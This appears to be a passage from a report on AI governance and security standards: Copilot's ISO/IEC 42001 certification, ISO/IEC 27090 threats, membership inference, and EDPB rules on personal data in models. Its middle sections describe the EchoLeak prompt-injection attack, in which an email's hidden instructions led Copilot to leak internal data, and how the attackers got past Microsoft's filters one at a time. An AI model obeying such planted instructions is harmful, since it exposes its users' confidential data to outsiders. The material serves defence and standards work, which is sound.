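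Much changed in the year between the audits. In 2025 Copilot ran mainly on one family of OpenAI models, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*. By 2026 it also offered Anthropic's Claude models, and Microsoft had reorganised its internal reviews and brought another product into the system. If an auditor finds nothing to improve after such a year, either the system is very well run or the audit was not thorough. The announced result doesn't show which, so the audit report is more useful to a customer than the headline.

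### Reading the scope as a customer

Microsoft publishes the certificate, its scope statement and the audit report on its Service Trust Portal. Microsoft's public web pages cover only some of a customer's questions.

| Question | What Microsoft has announced | What to look for in the certificate and report |
|---|---|---|
| Which services? | Copilot and Copilot Chat; Copilot Studio added in 2026, as Help Net Security reports | The exact product the customer uses |
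| Which role? | Developing, deploying and operating Copilot, according to Bell | Whether Microsoft counts as producer, provider or both, and how it treats models it buys in |
| Which locations? | None named by Bell or in the overview | The sites and teams in scope, and which of them the auditors visited |
| Which controls are left out? | None named by Bell or in the overview | The Statement of Applicability and its reasons |

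The overview in the table, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, lists only Copilot and Copilot Chat as certified services. Customers use the third product, Copilot Studio, to build their own AI agents. A company that relies on those agents should therefore confirm that its copy of the certificate dates from after the 2026 audit.

Certification scope also varies between products from the same supplier. In July 2025, Microsoft announced a separate certification for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which developers use to add AI models to their own software. The answer "Microsoft has ISO/IEC 42001" in a supplier questionnaire therefore isn't useful to a bank that gives its staff Copilot and builds a customer chatbot on Foundry, because the bank has to check both certificates.

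Microsoft develops Copilot but gets one of its models, Claude, from Anthropic. Help Net Security reports that outside model suppliers first go through Microsoft's security and privacy reviews, and that customers can switch off those suppliers' models. Mastermind could check whether Microsoft carried out such a review, but that would not be an audit of Anthropic, so a customer that cares how Anthropic trains its models needs evidence from Anthropic.

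The largest omission is the customer's own account. Collab365 points out that the certification doesn't cover the content, permissions or agents in it. Copilot draws on files that the person asking is allowed to open. If a company has left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff, Copilot can help any of them find it, and Microsoft will still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft offers tools for finding and closing such gaps, including one that limits Copilot's search to approved sites, but the company has to configure them. Microsoft also tells customers seeking their own certification that they can use its certificate as support, but must have an assessor examine their own controls.

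### How many certificates exist

The ISO Survey, the yearly count of certificates to ISO's management standards, first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the announcement by the new accreditation organisation Global ACI, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards in the survey on 31 December 2025. Three standards account for about 2.95 million of these: ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO 45001 on safety at work. The remaining 330,000 or so are for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and all the other standards.

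ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709 certificates in the previous year's survey, according to a chart by the certifier GlobalSTD, *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025). That is a large number for a standard on one specialised subject, but about a sixteenth of the latest ISO 9001 figure.

Any count the survey gives for ISO/IEC 42001 includes only certificates from certifiers with recognised accreditation, so it leaves out the least trustworthy ones. The survey also counts certificates rather than AI systems. Microsoft's certified management system for Copilot now covers three products, but its certificate would count the same as a small company's certificate for a single chatbot.

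A buyer can check a single supplier's certificate in IAF CertSearch, the accreditors' database, which is more reliable than a logo on the supplier's website. IAF (2025) also offers a direct connection to companies' purchasing software, so buyers can notice when a supplier's certificate lapses.

### Whether certification improves results

The effects of certification are hard to measure, even for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which has more than 25 years of certificates. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), an article from the Estonian standards body EVS, says that until this year there was no clear evidence on whether the standard affects emissions intensity at national scale. It then reports preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada, which used more than two decades of data from many economies. A 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates was associated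 with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. If that ratio held for larger changes, a country that doubled its certificates would have about 9% lower emissions intensity.

This association between countries' totals doesn't show that certificates caused the fall. Countries where many companies seek certification may also have stricter environmental laws or may be moving from heavy industry to services, and either would lower emissions regardless of certification. The Standards Council also has an interest in the answer. Even taken at face value, the result concerns an environmental standard and provides little evidence about whether an AI management system prevents data leaks.

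A comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 is not yet possible, because the first official count is for the end of 2025 and gives researchers one point in time instead of 20 years. Neither Bell's announcement nor Help Net Security's report of the second audit includes incident figures from before and after certification, so the Copilot case doesn't provide a measurement either.

Security incidents will be harder to study than emissions, because certification can change how many of them a company notices. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and detects eight. After setting up a management system, it has 15 and, with better monitoring, detects 12. Recorded incidents have risen by 50%, although actual incidents have fallen by 25%. Researchers would need incident data from outside the company, such as reports by independent security testers, and would have to compare certified companies with similar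 ones that applied later. Without that comparison, their results would mostly reflect the fact that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates.

Researchers disclosed a serious prompt-injection flaw in Copilot in 2025, the year of its first certificate. This shows that a certified product can have such a flaw, but a single case can't show whether Copilot would have had more of them without the management system.

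### Can a certificate replace a supplier review?

Suppliers advertise their certificates as a way to shorten purchasing. Airship (2026), which sells customer-messaging software, announced in October that its ISO/IEC 42001 certification would help clients "streamline procurement". If 500 customers each spend two days questioning the same supplier about its AI policy, they use 1,000 working days to collect roughly the same answers. One audit of a few weeks could replace most of that work. The auditors would probably also learn more, because they can interview engineers and read internal records that no supplier would show to 500 customers. A small buyer has no chance of inspecting Microsoft, so without a certificate it often has to rely on a questionnaire that the supplier's sales team fills in.

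Critics object that the certificate attests to a process. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance threshold, so a supplier can follow its own procedures faithfully and still sell a product that a particular customer ought to reject. Critics also object that the supplier chooses and pays the certifier, and can switch to another for next year's audit if this year's was unpleasant. This gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, which can affect an audit even if no auditor consciously acts on it. PECB, which earns money from certification and training, uses the term "audit-washing" for certificates with little substance, and recommends accreditation as protection against them.

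Accreditation only partly addresses the concern that clients pay their certifiers, because certifiers also pay their accreditation bodies and assessors watch only some of the audits. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover, which gives them a financial reason to be careful. The draft states that this cover is for failures connected with the certification and is not product liability, so Mastermind's insurer is unlikely to pay a customer harmed by a wrong answer from Copilot.

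More disclosure would better serve customers who want to judge the evidence themselves. In November 2025 Microsoft added a certification from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, explains that this certification combines the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with further documents about AI, and that the Alliance keeps a public registry. Disclosure still depends on the supplier's cooperation, but outsiders can at least compare what several suppliers have disclosed.

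The objection about process seems right to us, and it limits how much of a review a certificate can replace. Once a buyer has checked the certificate's scope and accreditation, it can reasonably drop the general questions, such as whether the supplier has an AI policy, assesses its risks and trains its staff. It should keep the questions whose answers depend on its own situation. For Copilot, those include which files the assistant will be able to reach, which model suppliers the buyer will allow, and how the assistant behaves when an employee receives an email containing hostile instructions. Answering the last question requires a test on the buyer's own configuration, which no auditor of Microsoft's management system will have done.

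## Prompt injection in an office assistant: ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats

In January 2025, two months before Microsoft announced Copilot's certification, Aim Security privately reported a serious flaw in the assistant. An outsider could get Copilot to disclose an employer's internal data by sending an employee a single email. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, is a case of prompt injection, one of the attacks that ISO/IEC 27090 covers. Several defences against prompt injection extend controls that an organisation certified to ISO/IEC 27001 probably already has.

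### What happened

Copilot answers a question by searching the emails and files that the employee has permission to open, then passing the most relevant ones to a language model along with the question. The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for the assistant. The employee didn't have to open it. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the employee later asked Copilot about something the email mentioned. Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions in it, and the employee's software sent confidential details to the attacker while displaying the answer. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything.

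To protect against such attacks, Microsoft used one filter that looked for hostile instructions in incoming text and another that removed outside links from answers. It also limited the web addresses the software could contact. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how Aim got around each of these protections.

Microsoft had started repairs by April and finished them in May. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June 2025 Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both scores are based on the attack being simple, possible without a login and highly damaging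 to confidentiality. They differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond the flawed component, though it also counted a small risk of altered data.

No customer is known to have lost data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported a day after the disclosure that there was no evidence of malicious use, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June. Neither rules out an attack. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Aim reported it, and a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft was best placed to look for signs of an attack because it runs the servers, but it also had an interest in finding none.

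EchoLeak was unusual in needing no click, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts about a dozen earlier products with similar flaws. Each combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack. An office assistant needs private data to be useful and can hardly avoid hostile text if it reads email, so the way to send data out is usually the best one to remove.

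### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

ISO/IEC 27090:2026 addresses security threats and compromises specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle. It is meant for organisations of any type and size that develop or use AI. Its purpose, according to its scope statement, is only "to provide information" about the consequences of these threats and ways to detect and mitigate them.

According to ISO27001security's list of contents, ISO/IEC 27090 starts from existing practice, with clause 5 covering how information security applies to AI. Clause 6 covers the types of possible compromise, and clause 7 covers the mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with one another. Annex A relates attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets, such as training data or the model. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning. The final draft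 cited more than 100 other standards, studies and guides, according to IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026).

The standard describes at least a dozen threats. The main ones are in the table, with invented examples except for EchoLeak.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model | Someone plants false documents where a supplier collects training data |
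| Evasion | Crafts an input that makes the model decide wrongly | A fraudulent invoice passes an AI fraud check |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | An outsider learns that a hospital trained a model on a certain patient's file |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's answers | Repeated queries recover a recognisable face |
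| Model theft | Steals the model or copies its behaviour | A competitor trains its own model on thousands of collected answers |
| Prompt injection | Puts instructions into what the model reads | EchoLeak |
| Output injection | Gets the model to produce output that harms whatever receives it | Another program runs a command contained in an answer |

Poisoning and prompt injection can both start with a planted document. Poisoning changes the model, usually during training, and can affect everyone who uses it afterwards. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while the hostile text is in its input. A company that buys an office assistant depends on its supplier to prevent poisoning, but prompt injection can reach the assistant through the company's own email.

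ISO and IEC sell the full text of ISO/IEC 27090, but much of the material behind it is free. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, runs the AI Exchange, which publishes 383 pages of guidance on AI threats and controls. The project contributed 70 pages to the standard, according to its *AI Security Overview*, and its founder reported the contribution to OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025). The ISO/IEC committee could change or drop any of those pages, so the Exchange's guidance is a good indication of the subjects and kind of advice in 27090, but not a reliable source for its wording.

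### EchoLeak in the form of an entry

ISO/IEC 27090 has about a page on each threat, covering what it is, the consequences of an attack, and how to detect and mitigate it. A security team can use the same format to describe its own incidents. For EchoLeak, the details have to come from research on the case.

The description starts with what the attacker can do. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no account and no access to Copilot, and could only send email. The victim was an employee who sometimes asked Copilot about work. The attack happened while the system was in operation, and the asset at risk was whatever information Copilot had gathered to answer the employee. Describing the attacker this precisely helps rule out irrelevant defences, such as stronger passwords.

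The consequences depend on what the employee is allowed to open. For a trainee that might be a shared calendar and some templates, while for a finance director it could include salary records and plans for an unannounced merger. CISA also recorded that attackers could automate the attack, so a company has to consider that many employees could receive such an email at once. If the leaked text includes personal data, the company may have to notify a regulator and the people concerned.

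Detection is difficult because the employee asks a normal question and gets a plausible answer. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends that such a system record which documents it used for each answer, whose permissions it used to find them, and which model version it ran. With those records, an investigator could trace a leak to the email that caused it. The same guidance advises logging document identifiers instead of the text, because a log of everything the model reads could itself leak data. Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 27090 covers this kind of interaction between mitigations.

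To mitigate the attack, Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from trusted text in the prompt, improving input and output filters, basing access on where a text came from, and tightening the rules on contacting outside addresses. They also relate each step of the attack to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The relevant controls include least privilege, limits on information flow, boundary protection and audit records. These controls predate AI assistants, which suggests that an organisation using ISO/IEC 27001 also has existing controls to build on.

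### Mapping the mitigations to existing controls

The table matches mitigations for prompt injection to the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, on which ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance. The matches for user access, the assistant's privileges and monitoring come from OWASP AI Exchange, as do the gaps for rate limits and unusual input. The other entries are based on what the controls cover and are more open to argument.

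| Mitigation | ISO/IEC 27002 control | What AI adds, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who can use the assistant | 5.3, 5.15, 5.16, 5.18 and 8.3, on duties, identity and access | Little |
| Limit what the assistant can read and do | 8.2, privileged access rights | The organisation has to assume that someone will manipulate the model |
| Log and monitor use | 8.15, logging; 8.16, monitoring | Patterns specific to AI attacks, and the documents behind each answer |
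| Stop confidential data leaving in an answer | 8.12, data leakage prevention | The model can reword or encode data, so fixed search patterns miss it |
| Filter hostile instructions from incoming text | 8.26, application security requirements, in part | Ordinary language has no fixed syntax to check against |
| Manage the supplier | 5.19 to 5.23, suppliers and cloud services | Tests for prompt injection, and notice of flaws the supplier has fixed |
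| Mark outside text as untrusted in the prompt | No counterpart | Specific to language models |
| Detect input unlike anything in the training data | No counterpart | Needs statistical methods and knowledge of the model |
| Limit the number of queries per user | No counterpart | Slows attackers who need many attempts |

OWASP AI Exchange finds no ISO/IEC counterpart for filtering sensitive output either. That seems too strict, because control 8.12 addresses the same problem and a company can extend it to an assistant's answers. The extension takes some work, since a tool that checks only outgoing email and file transfers would have missed EchoLeak, where the data left in a web request.

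Some of the missing controls matter more than others. OWASP AI Exchange calculates that with a limit of one query a minute, an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about seven days, which gives defenders time to notice. Such a limit helps against model inversion, which can take thousands of queries, but not against EchoLeak, where the attacker made no queries.

For a hosted product like Copilot, the supplier also controls much of what the table lists. Only Microsoft can change how Copilot assembles its prompts or marks outside text. The customer controls its employees' permissions, the sites that Copilot may search, its own monitoring and the contract. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27001 usually handles a new flaw by finding the affected version and installing an update (control 8.8), but Copilot customers had no version to look up and no update to install. They learned in June about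 a flaw that Microsoft had known of since January. Microsoft had good reason to keep it secret until the repair was complete, since an announcement would have helped attackers. A customer can still ask for a contract term that requires the supplier to give prompt notice after a repair and provide the records needed to check whether anyone attacked the customer's account.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an access control

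A company might include in its assistant's standing instructions a rule never to disclose confidential data to outsiders. The model receives this rule in the same stream of text as the employee's question and the attacker's email. Training makes the model more likely to follow the company's instructions than the attacker's, but doesn't guarantee it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers addressed by passing user input separately from commands, so that the database never executes the input. OWASP AI Exchange points out that prompts have no equivalent separation.

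File permissions stop a trainee from opening the payroll folder, however persuasively the trainee words the request, because the server checks the trainee's identity against a list. An instruction in a prompt, by contrast, only makes an attack less likely to succeed. If the instruction defeats 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 different emails still has an 87% chance that at least one works.

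Copilot's file permissions did work in EchoLeak, and it retrieved only what the employee was entitled to see. But an outsider's text directed a tool that held the employee's rights. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports the researchers' principle that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Copying the employee's permissions to the assistant is therefore necessary but not enough.

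The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that its task requires. OWASP AI Exchange applies it in three steps to AI agents, which are assistants that can take actions as well as answer questions. First, the agent gets no more rights than the person it serves. Second, it gets only the rights its task needs, so an agent that summarises email can read messages but can't send them. Third, it gets those rights only when it needs them. If one agent organises the work and a second writes the summary, the second needs only the text it receives, so it can work without access to the mail server.

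These limits have to be enforced outside the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* recommends a separate program that checks every action against written policy before it takes place. The agent receives only a permission or a refusal, and if the checking program fails, the action doesn't go ahead. Even an attacker who fully controls the model's output can then do only what the policy allows.

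To counter an attack like EchoLeak, such a program can also switch off every function that could send data out once text from an untrusted source enters a task. The employee still gets an answer based on private documents and outside email, but the assistant can't send it outside the company. This restriction also blocks some useful work. An employee who asks the assistant to read a customer's message and look up a product on the customer's website would have to do the second part by hand. Companies will be tempted to grant exceptions, and each one could let data out again.

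*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that any standard implementing the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for tool-using systems has to deal with privileges in the system's architecture. The paper infers this from the law, since the European standard on the subject was still a confidential working draft at the time.

Enforcing permissions doesn't ensure that an agent makes sensible choices. An assistant that is allowed to email customers can still send the wrong file to the intended customer, and the checking program won't block the email because the action is permitted.

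### How well current defences do

OWASP AI Exchange groups the defences against prompt injection into seven layers and considers none of them sufficient by itself. The first two, training the model to behave and filtering its input and output, reduce the number of attacks that succeed. The other five (human approval, automated monitoring and the three steps of least privilege) limit the damage from attacks that do succeed.

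A series of filters is weaker than its combined block rate suggests if an attacker can see which filter stopped each attempt. If three filters each stop 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But an attacker who can work on one filter at a time needs about ten attempts for each, or roughly 30 instead of 1,000. Aim had the time and access to work this way, and its researchers got past each of Microsoft's protections.

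Reddy and Gujral are more hopeful about separating outside text from trusted text, which they say could have blocked EchoLeak. One method they suggest is to put markers around outside text and instruct the model not to follow commands inside them. OWASP AI Exchange recommends the same technique but calls it a partial mitigation, because most models have no strict mechanism for ignoring marked text. The Exchange's view is more convincing, because the markers rely on another instruction in the prompt and so have the same weakness as the company's instruction about confidential data. A separation that the software enforces, for example by keeping outside emails out of any task that uses confidential files, would be much stronger.

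Human approval works for a few serious actions, such as payments, but people who receive many requests soon approve them without reading. EchoLeak also involved no step that anyone would have thought to submit for approval, since the employee only asked a question. Checking the agent's identity doesn't help much either, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has valid credentials.

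These judgements come from practitioners and the analysis of known attacks. They don't include failure rates, and a rate measured on one product might not hold for another. OWASP AI Exchange advises organisations to test their own filters in each language they support, because a filter may miss more attacks in some languages than in others. A company whose staff work in Estonian and English would therefore need to test its filters in both.

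Standards for agents also lag behind the research. Nannini and colleagues report that two major classifications of attacks on agents, one of them from OWASP, appeared too late for the drafting cycle of the European cybersecurity standard. ISO/IEC 27090 may have a similar gap, because its committee was finishing the text while companies were starting to let assistants send messages, run code and call other agents.

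### Is guidance enough?

ISO27001security objects that ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks and includes little on insiders or on accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power failures. The standard also largely leaves out harm beyond the organisation that owns the AI system. This description is accurate, but ISO and IEC can reply that the scope is limited to threats specific to AI, and that an organisation following ISO/IEC 27001 already has to consider power failures and dishonest staff.

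That reply is less convincing for accidents that involve the AI itself. When Copilot quotes from a salary spreadsheet left open to all staff, it exposes the employees listed much as an attack would, but a security team that works only from a list of attacks could miss this. The team should add accidents and insiders to its own risk assessment, which may not take long because many of the same controls apply. For example, narrower permissions limit the damage from an attacker's email, an employee's planted document or a careless setting. Harm to outsiders, such as customers whose details appear in a leaked file, belongs in the AI system impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001.

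The four years of drafting were a real drawback, but Aim disclosed EchoLeak with four weeks left in the German public comment period on the enquiry draft, so experts there could still ask for the text to cover it. An attack disclosed in the summer of 2026, when the final draft was already fixed, has to wait for a revision.

ISO/IEC 27090 contains no "shall", so it sets no requirements for suppliers. Guidance still has advantages in a field that changes this fast. Suppose ISO and IEC had required in 2024 that every AI assistant filter incoming text for hostile instructions. Copilot had such a filter and would have met the requirement, but EchoLeak would still have worked. Suppliers might also have worked on the required filter instead of better defences. With guidance, an organisation can drop a measure that no longer works and keep its certificate.

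The argument for advice over requirements is weaker for principles that don't depend on the latest attack. Enforcing permissions outside the model is an old idea in security, and it will probably remain sound however filters and models change. A requirement to do so could be short and checkable, and the main argument for leaving it as advice is that agents differ too much for one rule. European committees are writing requirements instead in prEN 18282, their draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act.

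In the meantime, an organisation can make the guidance binding on itself through its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment and Statement of Applicability. For an assistant that reads email, it could write a system requirement that, once a task includes text from outside the organisation, the software shall block connections to any address not on an approved list. A company that buys its assistant would make this a condition of purchase.

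Testers can check the requirement by placing a harmless outside email in a test account and having the software attempt connections to addresses that are not on the list. They should also examine any approved service that can pass requests on to other addresses, since the software could use it to reach addresses that are not on the list. This test gives much firmer evidence than a test of a filter. If a filter stops 100 out of 100 test emails, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and a real attacker will write emails that the testers didn't think of.

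## Personal data inside a trained model: ISO/IEC 27091, ISO/IEC 27701 and data protection law

EchoLeak exposed documents that Copilot had looked up to answer a question. A language model can also reveal personal data it was trained on, which file permissions don't protect. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data still contains that data. If it does, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the model as well as to its training data, and people may be able to demand that a company erase their data from the model.

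The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) states that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each case separately.

### How a model comes to hold personal data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training data well. A language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Its parameters contain no list of people, but the model can learn to repeat a sentence word for word if the sentence is unusual or appears many times in the training data. Researchers call this memorisation. The EDPB describes such data as "absorbed" in the parameters.

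Extraction means recovering the data by querying the model or analysing its parameters. The Board cites *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Extraction can also happen by accident, when the model outputs someone's details in response to an ordinary question. Those details may be wrong because the model infers them statistically, but the Board treats inaccurate information about a person as personal data too.

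Two of the attacks in ISO/IEC 27090, model inversion and membership inference, usually recover less. Membership inference reveals only that a record was in the training data, but that can still be damaging. If a company trained a model only on letters to people in debt, anyone who learns that a neighbour's letter was included also learns that the neighbour was in debt.

An attacker attempting membership inference measures how well the model predicts a record, since models usually predict text better when they were trained on it. But some text is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. The strongest attacks therefore train reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

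In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested this kind of attack on GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of public web text. The attack beat guessing, but only modestly in practical settings. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick the training record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many verdicts on single records depended so heavily on random choices during training that they were no better than a coin toss.

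These results are fairly reassuring for a model trained about once on each web page. They are less reassuring for a company that trains a model several times on a few thousand of its own emails, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Commercial models are also far larger than the ones in the experiment, and larger models tend to memorise more.

### When a model counts as anonymous

A model can't be anonymous under the Board's test if a developer adapted it to imitate one person's voice or built it to answer questions about people in its training data.

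Any other model has to meet two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and available technology, and any other information that could help identify someone. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can reach.

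The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", but says that both conditions must hold for "any data subject", which makes the test stricter than it looks. Suppose an energy supplier adapts a bought language model to draft replies to customers by training it on emails from 300,000 of them, and testers then extract the details of one customer in 10,000. Even at this low rate, an attacker could obtain the details of 30 people, and the supplier would find it hard to argue that the model is anonymous for them.

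### What the Board expects from developers and deployers

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence. The Board lists the kinds of evidence an authority may consider, without making any one of them compulsory or decisive:

- **Design.** How the developer chose its sources, filtered out or pseudonymised personal data, and trained the model. Differential privacy belongs here.
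- **Analysis.** Code reviews and internal or external audits that check whether the developer built the model as planned.
- **Testing.** Trials of known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and attempts to make the model repeat its training data.
- **Documentation.** Data protection impact assessments, the measures taken for each source, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

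The documentation should ideally also give the ratio of training data to parameters, because a model with many parameters and little data has more capacity to memorise. The Board warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted personal data from the model.

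A company that deploys someone else's model has its own duty to process personal data lawfully. If the model isn't anonymous, the Board expects the deployer to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the deployer's use of the model creates more risk for the people in the training data. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. An authority can consider that declaration, but it isn't conclusive.

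Most deployers will find this assessment hard to do well. The energy supplier can search for published decisions and ask the developer for documents, but it can't inspect billions of web pages. If it finds no decision against the developer, that may mean only that no authority has investigated.

The deployer also has a practical reason to ask, because an authority that finds unlawful training can order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The energy supplier's assistant might then stop working because of something the developer did years earlier. If the developer has made the model anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use, although the GDPR still applies to any personal data that customers and staff type into it.

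### What has changed since the opinion

On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy. Under the ruling, whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took the ruling into account in the draft guidelines on anonymisation it adopted in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from the Maltese regulator, the IDPC.

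*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. For AI models, this might mean that a developer with the original training data holds personal data, while a customer who can only send queries does not. Deployers would be unwise to rely on that yet. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the wording may change. The final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion. Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities are to use the criteria from that 2014 opinion, so part of the test for AI models will also change.

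The EDPB also adopted draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which recommend that developers define precisely what training data they collect and leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, developers could filter the data or replace some of it with synthetic data. A deployer can ask its supplier whether it follows these recommendations.

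EU legislators are considering a change to the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The National Law Review reports that the change was meant to follow the Court's ruling, but that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, expressed unease about it in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

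The member states agreed with the critics. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that it keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and negotiations can't begin until it does. For now, the existing definition applies, as interpreted by the Court.

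The Council's text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the text would presume that AI companies' interests outweigh people's rights, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply to all processing. Loyens & Loeff described the Commission's earlier version more mildly, as clarifying that companies may rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI. They can already do so under Opinion 28/2024 if they show that their interest is lawful and specific, that they need the data for it, and that people's rights don't outweigh it. If noyb is right, companies would hardly need to show the last of these. A model can still contain personal data even if the company had a legal basis for training it.

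### ISO/IEC 27091 and the privacy risks of AI

ISO/IEC 27091, still a final draft, guides organisations that develop or use AI on managing privacy risks. The enquiry draft is 31 pages long, according to ISO, and ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* summarises its contents.

Clause 5 of that draft sets out a process in which an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats privacy risks. The process resembles the one in ISO/IEC 27001, but the harm here is to the people the data describes. The energy supplier would ask what happens to a customer if the assistant repeats an email about unpaid bills or an illness, as well as how a leak would affect the company.

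Clause 6 covers threats to models, including membership inference, extraction of training data, model inversion, poisoning and insiders. It suggests controls such as limiting access, anonymising or pseudonymising data, and filtering inputs and outputs. These overlap with the evidence the EDPB expects, so one set of tests can serve both. An organisation that follows the guidance still has to decide how much leakage is too much, and the EDPB's test requires it to do so for each person.

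Clause 7 covers privacy engineering through the life cycle of an AI system. Annex A adds material for the privacy analysis, and Annex B contains a template for describing a use case. The supplier could write one description for drafting replies and a separate one if it later wants to predict which customers will fall behind on payments. The second use may need different data and could harm customers in other ways, even if the model is the same.

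ISO27001security finds the draft "rather academic and constrained". It objects that the draft leaves wider security management to ISO/IEC 27090. It also says the draft doesn't adequately address criminals who use AI for phishing and fraud, the general loss of control over personal information, or what happens to models and data when an AI company fails. But it welcomes the discussion of using AI to support privacy, for example to manage consent or detect violations.

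Some of these objections are too demanding for a short standard. Fraudsters who use AI, for example, are a problem for every organisation, including those that have no AI. A stronger criticism, from ISO27001security, is that the draft doesn't deal adequately with people who withdraw their consent after training and insist that a company delete or correct their data. That problem arises from training itself, and a developer can't solve it by limiting access or filtering. The criticism dates from December 2025 and applies to the enquiry draft, so the committee may have added something since.

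### Applying ISO/IEC 27701 to an AI system

Because ISO/IEC 27091 is guidance, an organisation that wants an auditor to check how it handles personal data needs ISO/IEC 27701. The first edition of ISO/IEC 27701, from 2019, extended ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation needed an information security management system before it could add one for privacy. The second edition, from October 2025, is a standalone standard, and DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* explains that an organisation can now have a privacy information management system certified separately.

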